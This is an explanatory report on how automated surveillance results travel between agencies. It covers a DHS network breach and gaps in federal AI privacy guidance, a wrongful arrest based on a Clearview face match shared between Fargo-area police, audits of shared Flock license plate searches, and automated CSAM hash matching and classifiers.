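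DHS disclosed very little. Its statement, reported by Satter for Reuters on 2 July, acknowledged an incident in an "unclassified legacy information sharing environment" but did not name the network. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, demanded that DHS give all its partners timely information about the breach, according to Defense One's *House committee wants details on DHS network hack* (2026). Staff of the House homeland security committee asked for a briefing. The security news site teiss reported that the DHS intelligence office, which runs HSIN-Intel, carried out the damage assessment. The office knows the material better than an outsider would, but it has an interest in finding that the damage was small.

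The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has begun a review of the hack and other incidents. A person familiar with the review expected it to point out that DHS was slow to tell Congress, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*.

### Gaps in federal guidance on AI and privacy

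GAO had already found weaknesses in the privacy guidance that federal agencies follow when they use AI, which comes from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, auditors convened 12 experts, who identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy. GAO judged that OMB's guidance could reasonably address ten of them. As of January 2026, the guidance gave direction on two (improving the skills of federal staff and expanding the use of AI with privacy protections in place) but did not fully address the other eight.

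"Not fully" includes challenges that the guidance addressed in part, and GAO compared the guidance with a list drawn from its experts rather than a legal standard. Agencies must still obey the Privacy Act, whatever the guidance leaves out. The more practical criticism is that OMB did not specify the known types of privacy risk that agencies should consider, such as an AI system revealing sensitive information from the raw data it uses. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps by updating the guidance or getting agencies to share what works. OMB did not comment on the draft.

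Such a risk could arise from the HSIN-Intel labels. Suppose an agency gave a language model access to the library and told it to leave out any product marked as containing personal data. The model could follow that instruction and still put a person's name in a summary, because the product's author had left the box for personal data blank. The summary would then reach readers who had never seen the original product.

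### California's audit of its fusion centers

California lawmakers voted nine to one in 2026, with four members not voting, to have the state auditor examine how the state's fusion centers operate (Johnson, 2026, *After Immigration Arrests, California Lawmakers Wonder*). Sabrina Cervantes, the Democratic senator who requested the audit, believes the centers have undermined a state law against helping federal agencies enforce immigration rules. Civil liberties groups also cited San Francisco police, who got around a local ban on facial recognition by asking a fusion center for help.

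Carl DeMaio, a Republican on the committee, called the audit "a political witch hunt" and said the centers were needed to detect terrorism during the war with Iran. Mike German, a former FBI agent who co-wrote the Brennan Center's study of fusion centers, replied that a time of danger is exactly when the public needs to know whether they work. The Senate's 2012 finding that much of the centers' reporting was of little use against terrorism gives his argument some support, but that finding is old, and a new audit could also show that the centers have improved.

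The audit will cover the State Threat Assessment Center and two local centers. According to the California State Auditor's *California Fusion Centers*, it will test whether they set and enforce data quality standards, and whether their procedures stop incorrect or misleading information from going out. It will also examine what they do after discovering that they have sent out something wrong, the step at which DHS failed in the water pump case. Other parts cover unauthorised disclosures and the centers' use of data systems and analytical tools owned by private contractors, including how the centers decide whether a contractor is fit to handle sensitive police information.

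Many of these tasks are qualified by the phrase "to the extent possible". The audit covers state and local oversight, so the auditor can examine how a center passes a report to DHS but cannot make DHS correct its copy. As of June 2026, the auditor had not published findings.

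## A face match passed from one police department to another

San Francisco police had to get around a ban to use another agency's face searches, but police in Fargo, North Dakota, had no rule about using them and no face recognition software of their own. In 2025, a Fargo detective followed up a match from the police in West Fargo, a neighboring city. The match was to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota, and she spent more than five months in jail.

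### From a fake ID to a warrant

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and false papers, including a fake US Army card, to take tens of thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area. West Fargo police had a similar case and used Clearview AI to search for the face on a fake ID from that case. Clearview's database holds billions of photos copied from social media and other websites. The department said in a statement to Sottile that Clearview "identified a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps" (*Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*).

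Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, later pointed out that the photo on a fake ID may not show the person using it. If a forger had copied a picture of Lipps from the internet, the software would have correctly matched the card's photo to her, but the police would still have had the wrong woman. West Fargo's investigators were in a position to know that they had searched the card and not the banks' surveillance footage. They decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anybody. But they shared the lead with Fargo at its request, according to their statement in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*.

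Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance photos. They also assumed that the card was the one the thief had shown in Fargo on 9 May, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. A call to West Fargo would have corrected the first assumption and might have tested the second. The caveat seems to have been passed on, since both departments describe Lipps as a "potential" suspect, but Fargo's detectives did not know which picture the match came from.

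Lucas Heck, the detective on the case, compared the footage with Lipps's social media pages and her Tennessee driving licence. According to InForum's *AI error jails innocent grandmother for months in Fargo fraud case* (2026), which drew on the police file, he wrote that she appeared to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type and hair. Her lawsuit says the two women differed in build, face and tattoos. Heck's was the first comparison of the footage with Lipps, and it may have been all that connected her to the woman at the bank counter. If he believed the software had already matched the footage to Lipps, he could have treated his own comparison as a second opinion. Zibolski told CNN that investigators had also taken steps "independent of AI", but did not make clear what they found. Lipps says nobody from Fargo called her, and her lawyers have seen no sign that anyone checked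 where she was during the frauds.

On 2 June Fargo police sent the case to the Cass County State's Attorney, the local prosecutor, who charged Lipps with eight felonies about a month later. On 1 July a judge signed a nationwide warrant for her arrest. Zibolski stressed that both the prosecutor and the judge had found probable cause, and called this "the criminal justice system at work" (Coen 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*).

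That describes the procedure fairly, but the prosecutor and the judge were reviewing Fargo's account of the evidence. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest tied to facial recognition* (Carmenaty, 2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, Heck did not disclose that the match came from the card. As with the Illinois water pump, each approval made the claim look better supported without adding evidence. Either official could have asked which picture was used in the search.

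US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting. They had a warrant, and it was not their job to reinvestigate the fraud. Lipps told the authorities from the beginning that she had never been to North Dakota, according to Jay Greenwood, who became her defence lawyer there. Nobody checked this until he asked for her bank records. They showed her depositing Social Security cheques and buying cigarettes and pizza in Tennessee around the time of the frauds.

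### Whose system produced the match

O'Neal's *Grandmother Held Without Bail After AI Software Error* quotes Zibolski's first description of the search as "an AI function through the North Dakota State Intelligence Center", meaning the state's fusion center. Greenwood gave a different account in Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother*, saying that police had sent a company some poor stills from badly placed cameras. On 24 March 2026 Zibolski corrected himself and said that the match had come from West Fargo's system and that nobody had sent the surveillance photos to the state center. Lipps alleges in her lawsuit, filed in September, that Heck received results from both a West Fargo analyst and the center.

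The evidence is strongest for the West Fargo search. West Fargo confirms that it used Clearview and shared the result, and both Zibolski and the lawsuit say the searched photo came from a fake ID. The first version of events may have been an honest mistake. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that Fargo's detectives thought West Fargo had submitted the surveillance photos to the state's system.

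It is less clear whether the center also returned Lipps's name. Zibolski's correction was about the surveillance photos, so someone could still have sent the center the photo from the card. The center's log of requests should settle this. KFGO, a local radio station, reported that Lipps's lawyers sent letters to seven agencies, including the center, to stop them from destroying records, and that Fargo police refused to release theirs because their investigation was still open. KFGO's list of recipients did not include West Fargo police or Clearview, the two institutions most likely to have a log of the original search.

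### Why a very large search returns lookalikes

A face search program turns each photo into a set of numbers describing the face. It compares the numbers for the searched photo with those for every photo in the collection and returns the closest matches. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), point out that this finds similar faces, most or all of which will belong to people other than the suspect.

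Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collection holds one billion photos, none of which shows the thief. Suppose also that the program wrongly matches photos of two different people once in every 100 million comparisons, which sounds extremely accurate. The expected number of false matches is the number of photos multiplied by the false match rate:

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10

So the search returns ten wrong faces on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it returns no wrong faces is about one in 22,000. If the thief is in the collection after all and the program finds her, her face is one of about eleven. The ten false matches may show fewer than ten people, since many people have several photos online. Yu and Wessler cite studies that found higher false match rates for women, people of colour, the young and the old.

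With the same program and a collection of one million driving licence photos, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.01, or one in every hundred searches. The smaller collection is less likely to contain the thief, but a match from it is much less likely to be a coincidence. A detective who doesn't know which collection a match came from can't judge how reliable the match is.

Looking at the faces again does little to distinguish the thief from the false matches, because the program selected them all for their resemblance to the same picture. Witnesses have the same difficulty. In several cases, police put the software's match in a photo lineup with people who looked less like the suspect, and the witness picked the match. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to such lineups.

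Checking where someone was is far more useful. The thief was in Fargo on particular days in April and May. People falsely matched from a worldwide collection could live anywhere, and very few of them would have been in Fargo on those days. Fargo police knew that Lipps lived in Tennessee, more than a thousand miles away, so they had good reason to make this check before asking for a warrant.

### Why she spent 163 days in jail

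News reports often round Lipps's detention up to six months. The dates that the police gave add up to 163 days.

| Dates in 2025 | Days | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July to 20 October | 98 | Tennessee | Lipps waited in jail; accounts of the reason differ |
| 20 to 30 October | 10 | Tennessee | Cass County knew that she was available for transport and collected her |
| 30 October to 5 December | 36 | North Dakota | Lipps appeared in court and could not pay a $100,000 bond; Fargo police say they did not know she was there |
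| 5 to 19 December | 14 | North Dakota | Her lawyer produced evidence, and the detective interviewed her for the first time |
| 19 to 24 December | 5 | North Dakota | The detective, prosecutor and judge agreed to drop the charges, and the jail released her |

Greenwood says that Lipps had to wait in Tennessee while she fought extradition. Travis Stefonowicz, who succeeded Zibolski as chief, told Fox News that Tennessee had held her on a probation violation. He also said that Fargo could not determine whether that hold or the extradition dispute had caused the delay. Lipps says in her lawsuit that she stayed in Tennessee while the authorities there resolved alleged probation violations involving earlier, unrelated conduct, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

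The probation matters are the best-supported explanation for at least part of the 98 days. She included them even though they weaken her claim that Fargo caused all of her detention. She may well have fought extradition too. Still, the marshals came for her because of the Fargo warrant, and InForum reported that the Tennessee jail booked her as a fugitive from North Dakota and held her without bail. It is unknown how long she would have spent there on the probation matters alone.

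Neither explanation covers the 55 days in North Dakota, when she was in jail only because of the Fargo charges. The police say they learned on 5 December that she was in custody. But an email showed that six Fargo detectives had received notice of her arrest in July, according to Kramer in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*. Perhaps the detectives knew of the arrest in Tennessee but did not hear that she had reached the local jail. Even so, a detective who read that email could have tried to arrange an interview, through her lawyer if necessary, five months before anyone did.

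Zibolski said there was no "easy mechanism" for the jail to tell his department when someone arrested on a Fargo warrant arrived. Fargo investigators now read the jail's booking list every day. A daily check could have spared Lipps up to 36 days in jail, though not the 108 she had already spent in Tennessee.

### The argument that a match is only a lead

Zibolski said that Fargo's leadership had not known about West Fargo's system and would not have allowed detectives to use it. "We don't know how it's run or how it's overseen," he told reporters. That is a good reason to distrust the result. By his account, the neighboring department's system was beyond the leadership's accountability horizon, but someone in Fargo could have found out that it existed. Atlas of Surveillance's *West Fargo Police Department*, an entry in a public database of police technology, records a $1,000 payment to Clearview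 in 2020. West Fargo also says that Fargo requested the lead, so the detectives may have known more than their chief.

West Fargo's position is that it offered a possible match and Fargo made the accusation. Police usually defend face recognition in the same way, saying that a match is only a lead and that detectives must find other evidence before they arrest anyone. According to the lawsuit, West Fargo's policy let only specially trained officers use the software and prohibited arrests based solely on a match. But the policy applied to West Fargo's officers, who arrested nobody. Stefonowicz said that Fargo, which sought the arrest, had no separate policy because it did not run face searches itself.

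The defence is right about what a match can prove, and probably also right that the recipient has the main duty to check it. Even Wessler, who would prefer police not to use the technology at all, says that if they do, a match should be "only the barest lead", according to KVRR's *ACLU says police need to put in more work to their investigations*. But a recipient can check a lead properly only if it knows where the lead came from. West Fargo could have helped by sending the searched photo with the name and saying that it had searched nothing else.

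Fargo adopted its own policy on 25 March 2026, the day after Zibolski's press conference. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), officers may not use searches by other police departments or base an arrest solely on a match. They should submit every image from an incident to an approved state or federal center, and a supervisor must review the other evidence before a case goes to a prosecutor. A supervisor who reviewed that evidence carefully would probably have stopped the Lipps case.

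The policy has weaknesses, though. Officers must record which agency made the search and how many leads it produced, but not which image the agency searched. The policy lists a review of the person's social media as an example of further evidence, but Heck had already done that. It also does not specify how long the evidence behind a match will be kept, leaving that to the general records schedule.

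### Other wrongful arrests

By Yu and Wessler's count, US police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested 14 people from 2019 to 2025 after false face matches. O'Neal counts at least a dozen, and Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* calls Lipps at least the ninth. The true number is probably higher, since people may never learn that software led the police to them. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police made and how many arrests were correct.

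Four of the 14 people lived far from the crime. They were Lipps; Randal Quran Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested on a warrant from Louisiana; Robert Dillon, a Fort Myers man wanted by police in Jacksonville Beach, at the other end of Florida; and Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman wanted in Maryland. Yu and Wessler write that in all four cases police appear not to have investigated whether the person could have been where the crime happened.

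Williams's case involved more handoffs than Lipps's. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. An investigator at the bank sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told Montgomery County police that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was a suspect in the Montgomery County case.

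By then the account no longer mentioned software, and the others treated one county's unproven suspicion as a reason to suspect Williams. The police compared the photos themselves and thought the two women looked alike. Williams spent six months in jail after her arrest in June 2021. Yu and Wessler say that the police did not tell the court about the face search when they applied for a warrant. To get the log of that search, her lawyers would first have to find out who had made it.

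The same omissions recur in wrongful arrests involving face recognition, and police departments can prevent them. Supporters of the technology described an early case in Detroit as an isolated mistake, and fourteen cases in seven years may still be few compared with the number of searches. Under a settlement of the Detroit case, officers there may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has passed a similar rule.

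### Whom Lipps sued

Lipps sued the City of Fargo and Heck for $10 million in federal court on 15 September 2026. Her five claims include unlawful arrest and malicious prosecution. She accuses Heck of seeking a warrant without a proper investigation, and the city of failing to train and supervise officers who relied on face matches. She does not accuse Heck of running the search.

Her lawyers chose the defendants against whom they think they can prove a legal wrong and recover money, which does not mean that everyone else acted well. The law largely shields prosecutors and judges from such suits, even if they failed to ask questions they should have asked. West Fargo may be more useful to Lipps as a comparison than as a defendant, because her complaint contrasts its policy with Fargo's lack of one and says that its police did not think the match was strong enough for charges. Clearview supplied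 the search, but it could be difficult to prove that the software made a mistake if the photo on the card turns out to show Lipps.

Dillon's lawyers sued a wider group of defendants. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) names the City of Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the sheriff of Jacksonville, who heads a separate agency. The lawyers also ask for a permanent injunction, a court order that would govern the defendants' future conduct. Damages against Fargo would not require West Fargo to change what it sends with a match.

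Fargo denies all of Lipps's allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss her case with prejudice, which would prevent her from bringing it again, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The criminal charges against her were dismissed without prejudice, so the prosecutor could refile them. At his press conference, Zibolski apologised for the damage to the community's trust. He did not apologise to Lipps, because the police still did not know "who's involved and who's not involved". Her lawyers had asked for a specific statement that she took no part in the frauds. They still did not have one when she sued, almost nine months after her release, according to Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026).

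## License plate readers: what audits of shared searches found

Lipps's lawyers had to write to seven agencies asking them to preserve any records that might show who had searched for her face. By contrast, when a police officer searches a shared network of license plate cameras, the search is recorded in a log that each camera's owner can read. These networks should therefore be a favorable test of whether logging searches keeps agencies honest. In 2025 and 2026, researchers, journalists and officials read many of these logs and found thousands of searches that the cameras' owners had not explicitly approved and often had not noticed.

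### How a shared search works

A roadside camera photographs each passing car. Software reads the plate and notes the make, the colour and features such as a roof rack. The vendor stores the result, called a read, with its time and place. An officer can look up where a car has been, or put its plate on a "hot list" and receive an alert when a camera next picks it up. These audits mainly concerned misuse, such as an accurate read going to somebody with no right to it, rather than plates the software can misread.

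Flock Safety is the largest US vendor, with cameras in more than 4,000 communities by August 2025, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Each customer's cameras form a network, and the customer chooses who may search it: nobody, named agencies, agencies within a certain distance, or any agency in the state or the country. Once an agency has access, its officers can search without asking again, as San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026) explains. (A civil grand jury is a panel of Californian citizens that investigates local government.)

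Flock gives each customer one log of searches by its own officers and another of searches of its cameras by outsiders. Each entry records who searched and when, the plate, the period covered, the number of networks and cameras, any case number, and the officer's reason. It does not record whether the search found the car or who eventually received the result.

For years officers could type anything as the reason for a search. The grand jury found that 13.1% of the California searches in one local agency's 2025 log gave only the word "Investigation". Such logs can run to 25,000 entries a month, and at that rate a reviewer would read about 3,300 entries a month without learning why the search was made. Even "warrant" is ambiguous, since it could mean a judge's warrant or an administrative one from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

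### Washington: access that police did not know they had given

For *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) requested records from 48 police agencies in Washington State and obtained them from more than 30. Researchers compared each agency's sharing settings with its log of outside searches and found three ways plate data reached federal immigration agencies.

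| Route | How it worked | Extent in 2025 | Who appears in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Front door" | The agency gave the Border Patrol direct access | At least eight agencies | The Border Patrol |
| "Back door" | The Border Patrol searched without the agency's explicit approval | At least ten police departments | The Border Patrol |
| "Side door" | A local officer searched on a federal agency's behalf | Two searches marked "ICE" by a user at the Yakima County sheriff's office, plus thousands of immigration-related searches by police in other states | The local officer |

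A state law, Keep Washington Working, bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. UWCHR believes the Yakima County searches almost certainly violated it. That is probably right, though nobody can tell from the typed reason, "ICE", why the agency wanted the car. If the user had typed "investigation" instead, the researchers would have had no reason to pick out those two entries.

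The cause of the back-door searches is disputed. Flock said that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, had asked police departments for access under a pilot program and that many had accepted. The news site 404 Media concluded that CBP could search nearly the whole national network. UWCHR raises the possibility that departments turned on "National Lookup", a feature that gave other agencies around the country access to their cameras, without realising that those agencies included the Border Patrol. The records did not show who had turned the feature on.

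In UWCHR's table, Renton and Prosser listed no agencies outside Washington, yet the Border Patrol searched both. This weakens UWCHR's suggestion that Olympia and Mount Vernon escaped immigration searches because they shared only with agencies in the state. Renton's settings listed 91 organisations that shared their cameras with it, but its officers' searches covered as many as 6,511 networks, so an administrator who checked the list of partners would have badly misjudged which agencies were connected.

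### Illinois: a law without a specific penalty

Illinois has a stricter law, which since 2024 has barred operators of plate readers from sharing data for enforcing immigration law or other states' abortion bans. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions*, also bars police from sharing the data with an out-of-state force unless that force declares in writing that it will respect those limits.

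Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias, whose office handles plate reader policy, announced his first findings in June 2025. Outsiders had searched the cameras of Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb, 262 times for immigration-related reasons between mid-January and the end of April, according to *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says* (Adams, 2025). Giannoulias said 46 out-of-state agencies had unlawfully searched Illinois records, and he told Flock to block their access.

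Mount Prospect had opted into National Lookup. Its police chief told the Daily Herald that he was upset with agencies that had agreed to follow Illinois law and then broken it. But the state complained that Mount Prospect had given agencies access without written declarations, so some of them may never have agreed to follow that law.

In August, Giannoulias reported on a sample of 12 local agencies. His office said that Flock lacked proper safeguards and had been running the CBP pilot without its leadership's knowledge, according to Wednesday Journal (2025). Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted that the company had not created separate permissions for federal users. Flock paused its federal pilots nationwide but disputed that it had broken the law.

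It is therefore well established that safeguards were missing, but less so that the searches had an unlawful purpose, because Giannoulias did not say that CBP had been looking for immigration offenders. Findings from 12 agencies also cannot show how widespread the problem was in a state where about 90 police departments were known to use Flock. The problem was not limited to Flock. Giannoulias later found that police in Forest Park had shared plate data with CBP through a Motorola Solutions system, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

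Adams (2025) points out in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* that the law carries no specific penalty for any of this. Giannoulias could order access shut off and refer the matter to the attorney general, but either step did little for a driver whose location data had already left the state.

### The Texas abortion search

The search that prompted the Illinois audit took place on 9 May 2025. A sergeant in the sheriff's office of Johnson County, Texas, looked for a woman's car and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female." He searched twice, first through the previous week's records from 17,684 cameras, then through the previous month's records from 83,345 cameras. The second search included cameras in Illinois and Washington, where abortion is legal.

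Sheriff Adam King said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death. Flock repeated his account and said she had never been under criminal investigation. The EFF, a digital rights group that opposes plate readers, then obtained the case records, which showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". Both searches listed that investigation's case number. The woman's partner had called the deputies more than two weeks after the abortion. Investigators asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge her and learned that Texas law did not allow it.

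The sergeant gave another motive in a report quoted in 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*. He wrote that the call from the woman's partner did not make sense and that he feared the man had hurt her. He filed the report almost a month later, after the search had become a national controversy, so it deserves some caution. But his suspicion was reasonable. The woman later told deputies that her partner had choked her and put a gun to her head, and prosecutors charged him in connection with the assault.

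One officer may well have been worried about her while others considered charging her. The sheriff's version is harder to believe, since none of the released police reports mentions a worried family. Flock's spokesman now stresses that the authorities said she could not be charged, which is true, but they had investigated first. Body camera footage might settle what the deputies wanted, but the sheriff's office has refused to release it.

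Responsibility for the search depends on which state's law applies:

- The Illinois rule on written declarations binds the agency that shares the data. If Mount Prospect had no declaration from Johnson County, it broke the rule whatever the sergeant's motive, although it probably knew nothing of the search.
- The Texas deputies knew why they were searching, but that rule put no duty on them. If they had signed a declaration and then broken it, Illinois would still have had no specific penalty to impose.
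- Cameras in Yakima and Prosser, Washington, were also part of the search. Washington had no law on the use of plate readers at the time.
- Flock set up the feature that let one query reach 83,345 cameras. It regards the choice to share as its customers' own.

King has since faced several felony charges. The accusations described in KERA News' *Johnson County Sheriff charged with 2 new felonies* (2026) concern his conduct towards employees, retaliation and a county laptop, not the search.

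### San Francisco: searches through a fusion center

Flock's sharing permissions apply only between the two agencies involved. If San Francisco shares with a second agency and that agency shares with a third, the third cannot search San Francisco's cameras. In May 2026, San Francisco police discovered how people had got around this restriction.

California bars its police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. San Francisco had given access to its plate data to the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, an in-state fusion center. The center had let analysts from the Western States Information Network, a federally funded body in Sacramento, use its access at night. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that those analysts ran 299 searches in about a year for some three dozen federal and out-of-state agencies.

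Police chief Derrick Lew told the San Francisco Police Commission (2026) that the analysts had not known about the California law. This probably explains how his auditors caught them, because their log entries named the outside agencies. Analysts who knew they were breaking the law would have had good reason to leave those names out.

Lew said that none of the searches mentioned immigration or abortion. Many concerned serious crimes, including homicide and child sexual abuse, so some of the unlawful searches may have done good. But the agencies included the Internal Revenue Service, which had sent ICE the addresses of about 47,000 people the year before (Mission Local, 2026). Lew said in KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026) that his department did not know which searches had found a car, so it could not say what plate data the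 analysts had passed on or where it had gone.

The police also said that no federal or out-of-state agency had ever had direct access to their system, which doesn't fit the earlier record. The San Francisco Standard counted about 1.6 million searches by outside agencies between 2024 and 2025, and the EFF had sent the department a legal demand over that direct access. The 299 searches were a small part of a much larger breach, but they took place after the department had supposedly closed its system to outsiders.

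### How long reads, logs and copies last

Each agency sets its own deletion period for plate reads, within whatever its state or city allows. Austin, Texas, required deletion after seven days, but the Office of the City Auditor warned in *APD License Plate Reader* that unclear contract wording might let Flock keep some of the data longer and share it. In San Mateo County, the grand jury found that five of 17 police agencies had a written retention period that differed from the one on Flock's public page or in the contract. The sheriff's office had not stated a retention period.

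How long search logs are kept is less clear, but they can last months longer than the plate reads. Eatonville, Washington, responded to a July 2025 request by releasing entries going back to December 2024. San Francisco's auditors went back a year. By the time someone reviews the logs, the reads may have been deleted, which would make it impossible to repeat an old search to learn what it returned.

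Keeping every result in the log would solve that problem, but it would also preserve the locations that the deletion rule was meant to remove. Recording only whether a search found anything and which agency asked for it would give an auditor most of the information San Francisco lacked, although an officer could still lie about who had asked.

Deleting a plate read from Flock's system doesn't delete copies that other agencies have made. Police who run a search decide how long to keep the results. The Texas sergeant, for example, wrote in his report that cameras had picked up the woman's car in Dallas. That sentence will stay in the sheriff's files even after the cameras' owners have deleted the plate reads it was based on.

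### The defence of shared searches

Langley responded to the first complaints by saying that sharing is "a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." He has a point about agencies that deliberately gave the Border Patrol access, because they could have refused and should answer for not doing so.

The defence fails where customers did not make the choice or could not see its effects. Kaste (2025) reports that other California departments could search San Diego's plate reads after the system's launch, which Flock blamed on a "miscommunication on implementation". According to the state of Illinois, even Flock's leaders did not know about the CBP pilot. Flock also had considerable control of its own. In early 2025 it removed the nationwide sharing setting for California agencies, which state law had never allowed them to use, and it could have done so years earlier.

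Police usually defend the cameras by pointing to the crimes they help solve. San Francisco's department says they contributed to a historic fall in crime. The cameras very likely help solve some cases, but crime has many causes, and studies disagree about how much plate readers help. Even if the cameras are useful to San Francisco's detectives, that doesn't justify an analyst in Sacramento running searches for the tax authorities.

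Flock and the police also argue that audits catch abuse. San Francisco's audit is the best evidence for this, but it also shows their limits. The analysts' searches covered more than 500 other agencies' networks, so hundreds of police departments could have found the same entries in their own logs. Lew said his department was the only one to discover the problem.

Many agencies do not seem to review their search logs. Sedro-Woolley, Washington, refused UWCHR's request, saying that it had never run the reports and so no records existed. Five other cities argued that logs their staff had not reviewed were not public records. Of the 17 agencies in San Mateo County, the grand jury rated the audits of seven as strong, four as partial and two as weak. The other four agencies produced no audits.

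The grand jury found no agency in its county sharing with outsiders as of December 2025. But it looked at lists of sharing partners, and the San Francisco searches would not have stood out there because the fusion center is a California agency.

Logs are more useful against misuse by an agency's own officers, because the agency can question and dismiss them. North Little Rock, Arkansas, fired a police sergeant for using plate data for personal reasons, according to DeFlock The USA's *Officer Fired for Misusing Flock Cameras* (2026). The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents of misuse, including cases of officers stalking romantic partners. When the officer works for another force, the camera's owner can cut off access and complain, but it cannot discipline the officer.

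### What changed by late 2026

More of the change came from Flock's product than from new laws. Flock put federal users in a separate category and excluded them from statewide and nationwide lookups. In December 2025 it began requiring officers to choose an offence from a list, and in California it disabled categories that conflict with the state's limits on immigration enforcement. In April 2026 it added a tool that alerts administrators to unusual search patterns.

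These changes help, particularly with careless officers. But an officer can still choose "theft" from the list, run a search for ICE and phone ICE with the result. *Flock Favors*, a study of police searches in New York by the campaign groups S.T.O.P. and LatinoJustice PRLDEF, describes patterns suggesting that officers hid immigration searches behind generic labels, though the groups could not prove this from the logs alone.

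Austin, Evanston and Mountain View ended or suspended their contracts with Flock. San Mateo County's agencies gave the grand jury 14 Flock contracts, only one of which expressly required the company to follow California's rules on plate data. The agencies must follow those rules anyway, but such a clause would give a city a clearer claim against Flock if the company caused a breach.

California's governor vetoed a 2025 bill that would have limited how long police could keep plate reads unconnected to a crime, citing cold cases. The state's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 for sharing plate data outside California, and the case was undecided as of August 2026. In Illinois, a bill to regulate plate readers was pending in March 2026, according to ACLU of Illinois' *HB 5151*. Minnesota already requires independent audits. In 2026, the Minnesota Security Consortium reviewed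 the first year of a small department's Flock system. The consortium has no access to the cameras it checks.

Elsewhere the national network remains open. Police forces searched the cameras of Twin Falls, Idaho, at least 631 times for immigration-related purposes in March, May and June 2026, News From The States reported, citing records obtained by an activist group. Florida's wildlife officers ran immigration searches that each covered more than 5,000 networks, 404 Media found. Many of these searches may be lawful where the officers made them, and officers now label some of them "Immigration (civil/administrative)". A town that objects to these searches can find them afterward by checking its log.

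## Automated child abuse reports from platforms to police

Police receive reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), without requesting them, from internet companies that scan their customers' files. US law doesn't require the scanning, but a company that becomes aware of CSAM on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that Congress established. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is and makes the report available to the police there.

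One set of reports took this route in the D.C. Circuit case *United States v. Johnson* (2026). In October 2020 Google's software flagged videos in a man's online storage and sent NCMEC 19 reports covering about 220 files. NCMEC's computers ran preliminary checks and forwarded everything to a police task force in northern Virginia, part of a national network for internet crimes against children. The task force referred the case to police in Washington, D.C., where Detective Thomas Sullivan opened three or four of the videos that December. Nobody at Google or NCMEC had looked at them. The software had flagged the videos correctly, and a jury later convicted the man.

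### Matching known files and judging new ones

Google's software flagged those videos because they matched ones somebody had already seen. When a Google reviewer decides a file is CSAM, the company stores its *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from the file's data. It then compares that hash with the hashes of files that users upload.

In exact matching, any change to a picture changes its hash, and two different pictures almost never share one. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) cites an estimate of one chance in nine quintillion. A false accusation is still possible if the reviewer misjudged the original picture. The software would then flag everyone who had a copy, and additional matches would not be further evidence that the reviewer was right. To guard against this, NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the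 list they share with companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Google apparently does not keep the original picture after hashing it, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Maher* (2024) notes, so anyone who doubts the label has to look at the new copy.

Cropping a picture is enough to defeat exact matching, so companies also use looser matching. Google's video tool, for example, can flag a video if any part of it matches a known one, even after slight changes. Both kinds are called "hash matches", but the nine quintillion figure applies only to exact matching.

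A *classifier* is a model that judges pictures nobody has labeled. Unlike a list of known files, it can find newly made images, perhaps of a child who is still in danger, but it also makes mistakes far more often than matching against a list does. If one new photo in 100,000 is CSAM and the classifier wrongly flags one innocent photo in 10,000, it will flag about ten innocent photos for every illegal one, even if it catches every illegal one. Parents take many photos of naked children, and the photo often doesn't show the context that makes it innocent.

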